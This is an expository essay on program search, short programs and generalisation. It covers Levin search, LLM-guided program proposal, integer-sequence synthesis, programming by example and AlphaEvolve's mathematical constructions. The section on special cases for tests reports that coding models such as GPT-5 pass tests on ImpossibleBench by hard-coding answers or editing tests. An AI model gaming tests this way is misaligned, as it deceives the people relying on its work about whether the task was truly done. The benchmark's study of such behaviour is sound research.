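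Skipping strings that aren't valid code still leaves too many programs to try them all. Even if valid code carries only 2 bits of information per character, FunSearch's 630-character function for the 512-point cap set is one of about 2^1,260 candidates. FunSearch tried only about a million, or 2^20.

Some programs also never halt, and a search that waits for one of them gets no further. Levin search, published in 1973, avoids this by working in rounds and limiting how long each program runs in each round. Round k runs every program of up to k bits. A program of ℓ bits gets 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit of length halves its time. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total.

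A program p that solves the problem in t steps finishes once its allowance reaches t, after about 2^|p| × t steps of searching. The logarithm of this number is |p| + log2 t, the quantity that Kt minimises. Finding a 20-bit program that runs for a thousand steps takes up to about two billion steps, or two seconds at a billion steps per second. A 40-bit program with the same running time takes up to 26 days to find, and a 60-bit one up to 75,000 years.

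Levin proved that if some program p quickly solves a problem whose answers are easy to check, his search method is slower than p by at most a constant factor, apart from the time it takes to read the input. This is because the method runs p along with all the other programs. But the constant is about 2^|p|, where |p| is the length of p in bits, so for a 300-bit program it is around 10^90.

### When the score gives no hint

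Levin search uses only whether a candidate program works. An evolutionary search can build on partial success if a partly correct program scores better than a useless one. Silva proves how much computation the search can require when partly correct programs score no better.

He treats a program as a fixed structure with open fields, such as the operation in each slot, and allows d possible values for each field. The search starts from some poor program. A group of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score, while some change to all of them at once improves it. The coupling width, κ, is the size of the largest coupled group. A combination lock with κ dials is an example, since it stays shut even when all but one of the dials are right.

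There are (d − 1)^κ ways to change every field in the group. Until the search hits one of the m ways that improve the score, each failure rules out only the combination it tried. Silva proves that any method that learns about candidates only from their scores needs on the order of

(d − 1)^κ / m

attempts in the worst case. This covers Levin search, simulated annealing and ordinary evolutionary methods, whether or not they use random choices.

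In one of Silva's settings, each slot has 54 possible values. If five slots are coupled and only one combination works, a search needs about 53^5, or 418 million, attempts in the worst case. If each slot affected the score separately, a search could fix them one at a time in at most 5 × 53 = 265 attempts.

The length of a program doesn't determine which of these situations applies. Silva constructs problems with k unknown binary fields that fall into coupled groups of size κ. When the target is random, the best possible search by score needs an average of 1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2 attempts. With 30 fields, the unknown part of the program always has 30 bits, but the cost varies enormously:

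| Fields in each coupled group | Average number of attempts |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 94 |
| 10 | 1,536 |
| 15 | 32,768 |
| 30 | 537 million |

A score that adds up a separate contribution from each field has a coupling width of at most one. Every pair of fields in a coupled group must interact, meaning that changing one alters the effect of changing the other. Computing the coupling width of a given problem can be intractable, so we usually can't check in advance whether a search is feasible.

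The choice of evaluator therefore matters. FunSearch's evaluator counts points, so the search can detect a gain of just one. An evaluator that recorded only whether a set had 512 points would give every smaller set the same score, so the search couldn't detect progress towards 512.

### Exchanging built-in structure for search

We can often make a search cheaper by rewriting the problem so that fewer fields are coupled. Silva's conservation law limits how much this can save. Let A be the number of bits it takes to describe the rewriting, and let S be the number of candidates that the search must still score in the worst case. For a target sequence x,

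A + log2 S ≥ c × K(x) − (a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length),

where c = log2(d − 1)/log2 d. With 54 possible values per field, c is 0.995. Each bit of built-in structure therefore removes at most one bit of search, which means that it at best halves the number of remaining candidates. If the shortest program has 100 bits and the rewriting supplies 60, the search must still score up to about 2^40 candidates, or a trillion, ignoring the small term.

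An extreme rewriting shows why there should be such a limit. Suppose we replace all the coupled fields with one switch that sets them all correctly. The search then has to try only one change, but describing the switch takes as many bits as describing the answer.

The law requires an evaluator that records only whether a candidate reproduces the entire sequence. Exactly one program in the search space must generate the sequence, and describing that program must take as many bits as picking one candidate out of the whole space. The parts of the program that the search doesn't vary must take few bits to describe. The rewriting must also be moderate in size and preserve the scores, the coupling and the single solution. The law describes a worst case, and a search can do much better when the score can guide it towards the answer.

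A method that examines the target directly, instead of only scoring candidates against it, can avoid the lower bound. In Silva's example with 30 coupled fields, a few arithmetic operations on the first term of the output recover all the fields. His system includes a method of this kind, along with searches restricted to particular families of programs. The system found the 74.5-bit program for rule 30 within ten minutes on one computer. Trying 2^74.5 programs at a billion per second would take more than 800,000 years.

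Such shortcuts miss some programs. One-way functions, which much of modern cryptography relies on, are easy to compute but hard to invert. Silva proves that if they exist, there are families of targets that all have short, fast programs, yet any polynomial-time method fails to find such a program for almost all of those targets. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) describes related results by Liu and Pass that connect one-way functions to the difficulty of computing time-bounded complexity for typical inputs. So even a strong guarantee that a short, fast program exists doesn't imply that anyone can find it.

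The conservation law barely constrains a search that uses a language model. If we count the model as built-in structure, its billions of parameters take far more bits than any program we might look for, so the inequality would hold even without any search. How much the model helps depends on whether those parameters contain anything relevant to the problem.

### How a language model changes the number of attempts

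Suppose a language model has probability p of writing a program that works well enough each time we ask, where p is the total probability of all such programs. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), so we need 1/p attempts on average and about 4.6/p for a 99% chance of success. If p is one in a thousand, about 4,600 attempts give us that 99% chance, even if the program is too long to find by enumeration.

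The search time, measured in bits, is now log2(1/p) instead of the program's length. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves more generally that if past data shorten the description of a solution by D bits, a model-guided search finds it 2^D times as fast. Training on a billion programs therefore helps only to the extent that they have something in common with the one we need.

The number of attempts doesn't measure the work inside each attempt, which can be considerable when a model reasons at length before answering. Pass accounts for this work by adding the logarithm of the amount of thinking to log2(1/P), where P is the probability that the model then writes the desired text. He uses the best stopping point in each run and takes the median over many runs, so that a very rare lucky thought doesn't affect the result. The sum is a version of Kt with the language model in place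 of a universal computer.

Pass uses this to measure the value of a prompt. A hint worth 10 bits cuts the computation needed to reproduce a particular program by a factor of about a thousand, by making the program more probable, reducing the thinking required, or both. As with the switch that sets every field, a prompt that contains the answer gets almost the full value. Pass notes that a prompt supplying a random string is valued at nearly the string's whole description length, although the string is useless.

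### Two hundred examples and five candidate programs

Singhal and colleagues tested how far a language model's proposals can replace enumeration. Their method, LLM-PV (for "propose and verify"), has the model propose programs and then uses held-back examples to choose among them. To learn each of 13 yes-or-no rules, it had 200 labelled examples, half of them held back, and could propose up to five Python programs. They then measured the chosen program's accuracy on 10,000 new inputs.

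Most inputs were strings of 100 bits or digits. Several rules concern parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing scores about 50. "Tools" means the model could run code while working on its answer.

| Rule | GPT-5-Thinking, tools | GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro, tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parity of all bits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
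| Parity of the first half | 100 | 51.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 random positions | 100 | 50.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 random positions | 100 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Contains a fixed pattern (first) | 100 | 78.4 | 100 |
| Contains a fixed pattern (second) | 100 | 64.7 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 100 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Correctly nested brackets | 100 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| Parity after one step of rule 30 | 100 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
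| Prime number | 100 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Prime number after adding 47 | 80.6 | 64.0 | 68.1 |
| Graph with many separate parts | 96.9 | 51.0 | 96.1 |
| Parity of the SHA-256 hash | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.3 |

With tools, GPT-5-Thinking scored 100% on ten of the 13 rules. For at least one of five attempts to succeed 95% of the time, each must have a success probability of at least 45%, so the model was evidently very likely to write a correct program for many of these rules. Each attempt could involve a lot of work, though, because the model ran at high reasoning effort and could use up to 20,000 tokens and 20 minutes.

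Without tools, the same model reached 100% on only one rule and stayed within three points of chance on eight. One of these eight was the palindrome rule, which takes 12 characters of Python (`x == x[::-1]`). A correct program would have made no errors on the held-back examples, so the method would have selected it if it had been among the candidates. Each non-palindrome differed from a palindrome by one flipped bit, which probably made the pattern hard to see without running code.

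When each label is the parity of ten positions out of 100, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the positions. A rule based on the wrong positions agrees with the labels only about half the time, even if nine of the ten are right, so the score doesn't show whether a guess is close. This kind of coupling between positions makes search by score slow.

But each example can also be read as an equation about which positions matter. A hundred examples give a hundred equations in a hundred unknowns, and standard elimination solves them or leaves a few possibilities. GPT-5-Thinking solved the problem this way, according to a published reasoning trace. Calculating the answer from the examples takes much less computation than guessing rules and scoring them.

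Singhal and colleagues also tried a conventional program search, using a genetic algorithm that built formulas from NOT, AND, OR and XOR, with a small penalty for size. It failed on parity of three positions, scoring 47%, even though the correct formula needs only two XOR operations. A run could test at most 40,000 formulas (500 in each of 80 generations), but there are 161,700 ways to choose three positions. Preferring short formulas does not help find the right positions, because every choice gives a formula of the same size.

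Training neural networks by gradient descent failed for a different reason. The researchers trained a transformer with 75 million parameters from scratch on 100,000 examples of parity at ten positions. It fitted at least 99.8% of the training examples but scored 50.7% on new ones. By the Occam bound, any program that fitted all these examples and was as short as the correct one would be right on at least 99.5% of new ones. The examples therefore contained enough information to find the rule, but gradient descent didn't find it.

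Singhal and colleagues also prove that, at a fixed numerical precision, the number of fresh examples a simplified form of gradient descent needs grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of possible parity rules. Enumeration needs far fewer examples but has to test a huge number of programs. Having the model write programs also worked better than asking it for answers directly. When GPT-5-Thinking with tools had to label new inputs itself, it scored 79% on parity at ten positions and 62% on prime numbers.

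### Short rules that the proposals miss

Every method failed on the SHA-256 rule. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, and the label is the parity of those bits. Python's standard library includes the function, so the correct program is about one line long and runs almost instantly. Any language model that can write code has seen SHA-256 many times. If one of the five candidates had been the correct program, it would have been easy to recognise, because it would have matched all 100 held-back examples, and random guessing has a 1 in 2^100 chance of doing that. But nothing in the examples suggested trying SHA-256.

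Adding 47 before testing for a prime number makes the program only three characters longer. Yet GPT-5-Thinking's score with tools dropped from 100% to 80.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 100% to 68.1%. The wording of the prompt doesn't explain this, since GPT-5-Thinking scored between 77.9% and 86.7% on five versions of it. The scores probably dropped because a prime test is a familiar program, but the model has to use the data to work out one shifted by an arbitrary number.

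A short rule is therefore useful in practice only if the search proposes it, and that can depend more on how familiar the rule is to the model than on a few characters of length. The experiment probably shows LLM-PV at its best, because parity, palindromes, brackets and primes are textbook exercises. Singhal and colleagues expect good proposals to become less likely as programs get longer or less like the model's training data. On five ordinary data tables, where there may be no exact short rule, their method did about as well as standard learning methods.

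### Compressing audio, text and DNA with programs

*The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for the shortest Python program that prints a given sequence. Some sequences were 128 bytes of real data from speech recordings, Wikipedia and human DNA, and others were generated by random programs. The baseline was gzip, an ordinary compression tool that mainly exploits repetition.

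The models of the time did badly. On real data, GPT-4o's programs printed the correct sequence 36% to 84% of the time, depending on the type of data, and those of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model tested, did so 7% to 36% of the time. Even GPT-4o's correct programs, once gzipped, averaged 1.3 to 1.9 times the length of the gzipped sequence. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, more than 95% of the two models' correct programs for real data were memorized solutions that just repeated the input in some form.

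This doesn't prove that the models missed shorter programs, because nobody knows whether any exist for 128 bytes of speech or DNA. The break-even rule favours a table when there is so little data. The generated sequences are better evidence of a failure to search, since each came from a known program with simple steps. GPT-4o reproduced only 45% of them.

Training on similar programs made a large difference. Yoran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million pairs of generated programs and their outputs. The model then wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new generated sequences, and these programs averaged 0.56 times the length of gzip's output. It almost never produced a correct program for real data of the same length. The training had made one family of programs easy to find, but the real sequences apparently had no short programs in that family, or none that the model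 could find.

There is little evidence on how newer models would do. As of June 2026, the test's public leaderboard, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, listed only gzip and models from the original paper.

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, ran a similar test on slightly later models, all from early 2025 or before, asking for formulas that reproduce 100 short binary sequences. GPT-4.5 got every sequence right, but always by listing the positions of the 1s. Claude 3.7 did the same for 81% of the sequences and got the rest wrong, while several other models printed the sequence itself. For a short sequence, such a list may well be the shortest description available, so these answers are weak evidence that the models can't compress. The models did much better on sequences of integers, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute to the models having memorized formulas in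 training.

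## Sequences and examples: whether the shorter program predicts better

When two programs fit the same known cases, we can run both on new cases to see whether the shorter one predicts better. Integer sequences suit this test because many have long published lists of terms, so a search can use the first terms and leave the rest for checking. The shorter programs tend to predict better, but part of their advantage comes from what researchers compared them with. Also, when the known cases cover too little, the shortest program that fits them is often wrong.

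### Small programs against fast ones

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the opening terms of more than 350,000 sequences. *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (Gauthier and Urban, 2022) describes a system that learns to write programs for these sequences, starting from random programs. Its language has 14 symbols: the numbers 0, 1 and 2, two variables, five arithmetic operations, a conditional and three looping operators. In each round, the system generates programs, keeps those that reproduce all the listed terms of some sequence, and trains a neural network on them. If several programs fit a sequence, it keeps the one with the fewest symbols.

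The system found programs for 27,987 sequences. The OEIS had 100 further terms for 12,639 of these, and more than 92% of the programs for those sequences also got the further terms right. Without longer programs for comparison, we can't tell from this result whether being short helped.

*Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023) compared how well small and fast programs predict further terms. For each sequence, the larger system in the paper kept the smallest program and the one that ran fastest on the listed terms, which were sometimes the same. It solved 78,118 sequences, of which 40,577 had 100 further terms. Among the programs that produced these terms within the time limit, 90.57% of the smallest and 77.51% of the fastest were right. The sentence reporting this result says "slow" where it should say "small", but the paper's introduction states that the smallest programs generalize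 better.

Many programs ran out of time. Working back from the percentages gives these approximate counts:

| Result on the 100 further terms | Smallest program | Fastest program |
|---|---:|---:|
| All correct | 23,440 | 22,880 |
| At least one wrong | 2,440 | 6,640 |
| Out of time | 14,701 | 11,056 |

If running out of time counts as a failure, the smallest and fastest programs succeeded on nearly the same share of sequences, 57.8% and 56.4%. But when they finished, the smallest programs were wrong only about one time in eleven, compared with more than one time in five for the fastest.

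The timeouts could also explain much of this gap. If the fastest program finished whenever the smallest one did, then the fastest programs also finished on 3,645 sequences where the smallest ones didn't, and those sequences may be harder. Even if the fastest programs got all of them wrong, they would still have made about 2,990 errors on the rest, against 2,440 for the smallest. The smallest programs would then keep some advantage, but it could be as small as two percentage points. The fastest program may not always finish when the smallest does, though, because a program that is fast on the listed terms can be slow on later ones.

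The comparison is also with fast programs, not long programs in general, and choosing programs for speed can itself do harm. One routine in the system's programs subtracts 1, 2, 3 and so on from a number x until the remainder is too small to continue, which takes about √(2x) steps. The language has no square roots, and its loops need a number of steps fixed in advance, so the programs use estimates such as 2 + x/5, rounded down. For x = 15, this estimate gives five, exactly the number of steps the routine needs.

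Gauthier and colleagues found more than 80 estimates of this kind, some of which give too few steps for some values of x. Selecting programs for speed favours the lowest estimate that works on the listed terms, and nothing rewards leaving a margin for later terms. The researchers also report that a common error was relying on an approximation to a real number such as π. A program that was neither the smallest nor the fastest might have predicted better than the fastest ones did.

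Keeping the smallest programs also helps the search more than keeping random ones. In a side experiment, Gauthier and Urban trained their network on a randomly chosen program for each sequence instead of the smallest. After five rounds it had solved 8,796 sequences, about 10% fewer than the worst of three ordinary runs. The random choices were already fairly small, since the search builds small programs first. But in the later system, keeping only the fastest programs worked about as well as keeping only the smallest, solving 31,421 sequences after 20 rounds against 31,520. Any consistent rule for choosing among programs may make the network's task easier.

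### Short programs that are obscure or wrong

A short program can be correct and still be hard to understand. One of Gauthier and Urban's programs tests whether a number n is prime with just 12 symbols. It amounts to the formula

((x × x!) mod (1 + x)) mod 2,

where x = n − 1 and "mod" gives the remainder after division. For n = 5, x × x! is 4 × 24 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so the formula gives 1, for "prime". For n = 6, it is 5 × 120 = 600, which leaves 0.

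Gauthier and Urban proved that this works for every n. If n is prime, (n − 1)! leaves a remainder of n − 1 when divided by n, by Wilson's theorem, and multiplying by n − 1 changes the remainder to 1. If n is composite, (n − 1)! is a multiple of n, so the remainder is 0, except for n = 4, where it is 2. The final "mod 2" is needed only to change that 2 to 0.

The code is hard to understand without knowing Wilson's theorem, although working it out teaches some number theory. The program is also slow because factorials grow so quickly, and it exceeded the time limit when listing the primes in order.

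In an earlier run, the system found a faster way of listing primes, but it was wrong. It used Fermat's test in base 2, which accepts a number n if 2^n and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so does 341, which is 11 × 31. The error comes after the first 68 primes, so a search that checks only those terms can't detect it.

A program that fits only a few terms can be very wrong about the next one. The OEIS lists only four terms of a simplified version of the Ackermann function, 1, 3, 7 and 61, because the fifth is far too large to print. The system found a 13-symbol program that reproduces all four by an unrelated rule, similar to the one for Fibonacci numbers. Its fifth term is about 13 trillion, far smaller than the true value. The program takes about 50 bits, at log2(14), or 3.8, bits per symbol. The four terms have only 12 binary digits in total, so the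 break-even rule gave no reason to trust the program.

Long programs, however, can be perfectly reliable. For the sequence x⁴ + 324, the system first found a program of 654 symbols, which was so long because it built 324 by repeatedly adding 1. That program was already right for every x, so when the system later found that 324 is 3⁴ × 4, the code became much shorter but no more accurate.

### Programs that compress and programs that predict

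Silva tested whether a program that is shorter than the data it fits also predicts what comes next. Before each search, he held out the last quarter of the sequence or the last 20 terms, whichever was longer. He counted a program as compressing the remaining terms if it reproduced them all and took fewer bits than they did. A prediction succeeded only if every held-out term was right.

The test covered 3,914 candidate sequences. Some came from the OEIS, some were step counts from variants of the Collatz problem, and most were the central columns of cellular automata. The results were:

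| | Predicted every held-out term | Missed at least one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compressed the observed terms | 2,383 | 17 |
| Did not compress them | 27 | 1,487 |

The prediction was right 99.3% of the time when the best program compressed the observed terms, and less than 2% of the time when it didn't. The two figures aren't comparable, because the second group includes many sequences for which the search found no program that fitted all the observed terms. The second figure therefore doesn't measure how well long programs predict when they do fit.

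There is also less evidence than the number of candidates suggests, because many of them are the same sequence. The 256 elementary cellular automata, for example, produce only 35 different central columns. The 3,914 candidates contain 2,095 distinct sequences, and Silva's system succeeded on 606 of these (29%), compared with 61% of all candidates. The 17 exceptions, which compressed without predicting, come from only nine underlying sequences.

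Some of the successes are easy. The system handles each OEIS sequence as remainders after division by small numbers such as 2, 3 or 4. The exponents of Mersenne primes are hard to predict, but all except the first are odd, so their remainders after division by 2 are almost constant. The system predicted those remainders but failed with every larger divisor.

Silva predicts each held-out term by combining the predictions of every program that fits the observed terms, weighting a k-bit program by 2^−k, as in Solomonoff's method. Three 41-bit programs that agree on a term can therefore outweigh a 40-bit program that predicts a different one, because their combined weight is one and a half times as large. The table supports trusting short programs collectively, but unlike Gauthier and colleagues' work, it doesn't compare a shorter program with a longer one for the same sequence.

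As a control, Silva shuffled the terms of 321 sequences and ran the search again. Shuffling preserves how often each value occurs but destroys the order. The system did not compress or predict any of the 201 shuffled sequences with a good mix of values, so the rate of false successes for such sequences is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

The other 120 sequences are more revealing because most of them consist almost entirely of one repeated value. The system compressed 29 of the 120 but predicted only six of those 29 correctly, or about a fifth, compared with 99.3% of the compressed original sequences. A short program can record where a few exceptions fall, but after shuffling, those positions contain no information about later exceptions. The rate was higher for the original sequences because most of them follow one rule throughout, which compression alone can't guarantee.

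For the cellular automaton rule 30, the search used 375 terms of the chaotic central column and found a 74.5-bit program, a fifth as long as those terms. The program correctly predicted all 125 held-out terms, which random guessing would do once in 2^125 attempts. For rules 167 and 181, which share a central column, the system also found a program of about 74.5 bits that reproduced 375 terms, but its prediction failed.

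The failure is surprising because the continuation was so simple. The column for these two rules consists of 1s except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The held-out terms cover steps 375 to 499, which include no power of 2, so they are all 1s. By the counting argument, fewer than one in 2^300 sequences of 375 bits has a program this short, so the program had certainly captured some regularity in the observed terms. Its prediction was still worse than always guessing 1.

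Other failures probably have a more ordinary cause. Two of the nine sequences that compressed without predicting count the zeros in decimal numbers, though one counts only the zeros at the end. From 1 to 99, both counts are 1 for multiples of ten and 0 otherwise, so a short program that tests for divisibility by ten fits perfectly until 100, which has two zeros. The correct rule is likely to be longer because it also has to handle numbers with more than one zero, which haven't yet come up.

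The 27 sequences that the system predicted without compressing show the opposite problem, where a correct program is too long to count as a compression of so little data. The sequence that came closest to being compressed was the remainder when the number of divisors of n is divided by 2, which is 1 if n is a perfect square and 0 otherwise. The search used 78 terms, which take 78 bits to store. The program it found predicted all 26 held-out terms but missed the compression requirement by 0.45 bits. When the number of divisors is instead divided by larger numbers, the remainders for the same 78 values of n take at least 123 bits to store, and a program of 97.7 bits both compressed and predicted them.

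A correct prediction doesn't mean the system has found *the* rule behind a sequence. Of the OEIS sequences on which it succeeded for more than one divisor, it used the same type of program each time for fewer than two in five.

### Choosing a program from a few examples

In programming by example, a user gives the desired output for one or two inputs and the computer writes a program to handle the rest. The best-known system is FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column once the user has typed an entry or two. Many programs fit so few examples. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) describes two programs for abbreviating names that agree on the given examples. One turns "Yoshua Bengio" into "Y Bengio" and the other into "s Bengio". Taking the fourth letter from the end of the first name would produce the second result, and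 in a four-letter first name that is also the first letter.

Choosing the shortest program doesn't reliably solve this problem. All of the following Python expressions turn s = "Emmy Noether" into "E Noether":

| Expression | Characters | Result for "Yoshua Bengio" |
|---|---:|---|
| `s[0]+s[4:]` | 10 | Yua Bengio |
| `"E Noether"` | 11 | E Noether |
| `"E "+s.split()[1]` | 17 | E Bengio |
| `s[0]+" "+s.split()[1]` | 21 | Y Bengio |
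| `s.split()[0][-4]+" "+s.split()[1]` | 33 | s Bengio |

Only the fourth expression is right, and three wrong ones are shorter. The first wrong one keeps the first letter and drops the next three characters. Adding "Alan Turing" as a second example rules out the expressions that memorize "E" and "E Noether", but not this one. It would fit any number of examples with four-letter first names, but a single example with a longer first name would rule it out.

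Early work on FlashFill looked for the simplest program that fitted the examples. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) instead used machine learning to rank the candidates. On more than 175 tasks from Excel's developers and help forums, this ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48, and one example was enough for 74% of the tasks. This mattered because Microsoft didn't want to release FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from one example.

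A learned ranking of programs can be read as a description length, as a language model's probabilities can. In the corresponding code, the programs people tend to want have short descriptions, whereas a program's character count doesn't depend on whether people want it.

Learned preferences help less when the tasks have little in common. Ji and colleagues compared four systems on 100 tasks that called for arithmetic with nested if-then-else statements. Whenever a system proposed a wrong program, a checker gave it an example where that program failed. The last column of the table gives each system's average number of examples relative to PolyGen's, using only the tasks that both systems solved.

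| System | How it chooses | Tasks solved | Examples needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PolyGen | Limits the size of the whole program | 97 | 1.00 |
| Esolver | Smallest program that fits | 9 | 0.97 |
| Eusolver | Small pieces, but any number of them | 67 | 2.42 |
| Euphony | Pieces that a learned model considers likely | 54 | 2.39 |

Esolver solved so few tasks because searching for the smallest program is slow. Euphony, which adds a learned model to Eusolver, solved fewer tasks than Eusolver. Ji and colleagues suggest that the programs were too diverse for a simple model to predict.

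They also replaced one part of PolyGen at a time with the corresponding part of Eusolver. PolyGen needed 64% more examples with Eusolver's method of building the if-conditions, but only 15% more with its method of finding the formulas for each branch. A yes-or-no condition is harder to identify because each example gives very little information about it. Limiting size therefore seems to help most where the examples are least informative, although the replaced parts differ in other ways too.

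When the examples came from random inputs instead of a checker, the gap narrowed, with Eusolver needing 1.65 times as many examples and Euphony 1.12 times as many. But these averages leave out the tasks on which the two systems ran out of time. Ji and colleagues then gave the systems more time and included the examples used in unsuccessful attempts, which put both ratios at 3.3 or more.

### Removing code that the tests don't need

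A cleaner test of length is to shorten a program and check how its performance on new cases changes. Thomas Helmuth and colleagues did this in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (2017). They evolved programs for a set of general programming problems, then repeatedly tried deleting pieces of each program. They kept a deletion only if the program's errors on the training cases stayed exactly the same.

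A deletion like this can't change the training score, but it can change the results on unseen inputs. For example, an evolved program might contain a branch that runs only for lists of more than 50 items, although no training list is that long. Training never tests that branch, so it is more likely to be harmful than useful. Helmuth and colleagues found that smaller programs tended to generalize better and that simplification significantly increased the share of programs that worked on unseen data.

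The result supports the preference for short code better than a comparison between different programs would, because the two versions come from the same run and fit the same cases. However, the result depends on where the untested code came from. Most untested code in an evolved program is left over from random changes, whereas a person may have had a good reason to write a branch that no test reaches.

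Automated repair tools have run into this problem. They start with a program that has a known bug and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and edit the code until every test passes. In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long and Martin Rinard examined the repairs that three such tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, produced for large C programs. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. Some removed features that users wanted, and some introduced security vulnerabilities.

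Part of the trouble was that some test scripts checked only that the program exited normally, not that its output was right. But a program with a feature deleted can also pass proper tests if none of them uses that feature. Qi, Long and Rinard built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as each of the other three. The earlier tools' ability to write new code had therefore helped them very little.

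A preference for short programs can favor a wrong repair when the tests are incomplete. Suppose a program crashes on certain image files because it doesn't check the length of a comment field. The proper repair adds the check, but deleting the code that reads comments also stops the crash and makes the program shorter. If no test reads a comment, both versions pass, and a search that prefers shorter programs selects the one that can no longer read comments.

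### Special cases for the tests

Instead of solving the problem, a coding model can pass tests by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. This is a memorized solution inside otherwise ordinary code. To measure how often models cheat on tests, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests to contradict the written description of the task. A model that follows the description must then fail, so every pass is a sign of cheating, whether by special cases or by other means such as editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks from real software projects.

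Special cases usually make a program longer, so a preference for short code should discourage them, but only if there are enough tests. Suppose each special case takes 40 characters and a correct function takes 600. With five tests, a function made entirely of special cases takes about 200 characters, so it is shorter than the correct function. With 100 tests, it takes about 4,000. If one test is wrong, as in some of the altered tasks, the shortest program that passes may well be the correct function plus a single special case.

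More tests don't discourage deletion in the same way, because deletion depends on which features the tests use. A program without the comment reader stays shorter than the correct one however many tests there are, and it passes them all unless one includes a comment. Hidden tests, like those Pelleriti and colleagues ran on evolved code, are a useful check for both problems.

Even when random tests reach the relevant case, they may take a long time. In one of Ji and colleagues' tasks, the correct program returns 1 if x < 0 and 0 otherwise, while a wrong one uses x ≤ 0. The two programs are equally simple and differ only at x = 0. If the inputs are random whole numbers from −50 to 50, each has a 1 in 101 chance of being 0, so it takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the error.

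The wrong program has an error of less than 1%, which is consistent with the Occam bound because the bound guarantees only that the error will be small. If the 0 matters, someone has to test it deliberately. A checker that looks for an input on which the candidate is wrong needs only that one test to reject it.

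## Mathematical constructions: general formulas and records without a pattern

A search for mathematical objects can find a formula that works at every size or one good object at a single size. AlphaEvolve has found both, but general formulas are much rarer. Several of its records are long lists of numbers in which nobody has found a pattern.

### Two ways of using AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. When they wanted a good object and didn't need to understand or generalize it, they used *search mode*, where each evolved program is a search routine scored by the best object it finds within the time limit. A single slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that searches millions of candidates.

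The final object often comes from a chain of routines. Early ones make large improvements to a random or simple starting point, and later ones make fine adjustments. These routines are hard to interpret, and the last one doesn't describe the object by itself, because it starts from what the earlier ones built.

In *generalizer mode*, a program has to build an object for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. The language model can also see the best objects found at small sizes, which may help it find a pattern and extend it.

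Georgiev and colleagues don't count how often this worked, but they mention looking for general programs in eight of the 67 problems:

| Problem | What the general programs achieved |
|---|---|
| Kakeya and Nikodym sets | New constructions for infinitely many sizes |
| Stacking blocks over the edge of a table | The known best formula |
| Covering a grid with rectangles | The known optimum, but reliably only when n is a perfect square |
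| Points and lines that meet often | One of the main known constructions |
| Overlapping thin triangles in a small area | Worse than a known construction until a prompt pointed to it |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality | 1.5, or about 1.533 with hints (the true value is 1.5675) |
| Sets with few sums and few products | The known bound, plus a gain that disappears at large sizes |
| Electrons on a sphere | Programs that still relied on numerical optimization |

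Only the first row contains new general constructions. This isn't a success rate for AlphaEvolve as a whole, because the researchers weren't looking for general programs in most of the other 59 problems.

### A formula for Kakeya sets

For a prime p, the points (x, y, z) with whole-number coordinates from 0 to p − 1 form a space in which arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes, adjusted the size of each resulting set for p, and averaged the results.

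One of the constructions that AlphaEvolve found works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It has exactly

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which is 53 of the 125 points for p = 5, and 266,501 of about a million for p = 101.

The main part of the set contains every point for which

x² + y + z + g and x² + y − z + g

are both squares, where g = (p − 1)/4. To see why this part contains so many lines, consider a line on which y changes by r and z by s whenever x goes up by 1. Its points have the form (x, b + rx, c + sx). The first expression then becomes

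x² + (r + s)x + (b + c + g),

which is the square of x + (r + s)/2 for every x, provided that b + c + g equals ((r + s)/2)². The second expression is always a square if b − c + g equals ((r − s)/2)². For any r and s, we can solve these two equations for b and c, so the set contains a line in each of these directions.

The construction covers the remaining directions, in which x doesn't change, by adding the points (0, y, z) for which y + z² is a square, together with the line of all points (0, y, 0). About half of the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are squares in this arithmetic, so about a quarter of all p³ points pass both tests in the main part, which gives the p³/4.

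The argument holds for all sizes, so it doesn't matter that the primes used for scoring were not a random sample. Counting the points exactly takes more work. The researchers gave constructions like this one to Deep Think, a Google AI system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and compared its formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

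The improvement is small, since the best earlier bound has the same first two terms, plus an error of unspecified size that grows in proportion to p. AlphaEvolve also found constructions in four and five dimensions that match the two leading terms of the best known ones. The four-dimensional construction is the same as one in a published paper outside a three-dimensional slice, apart from trivial changes of variable. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper, though the language model may have seen it in training.

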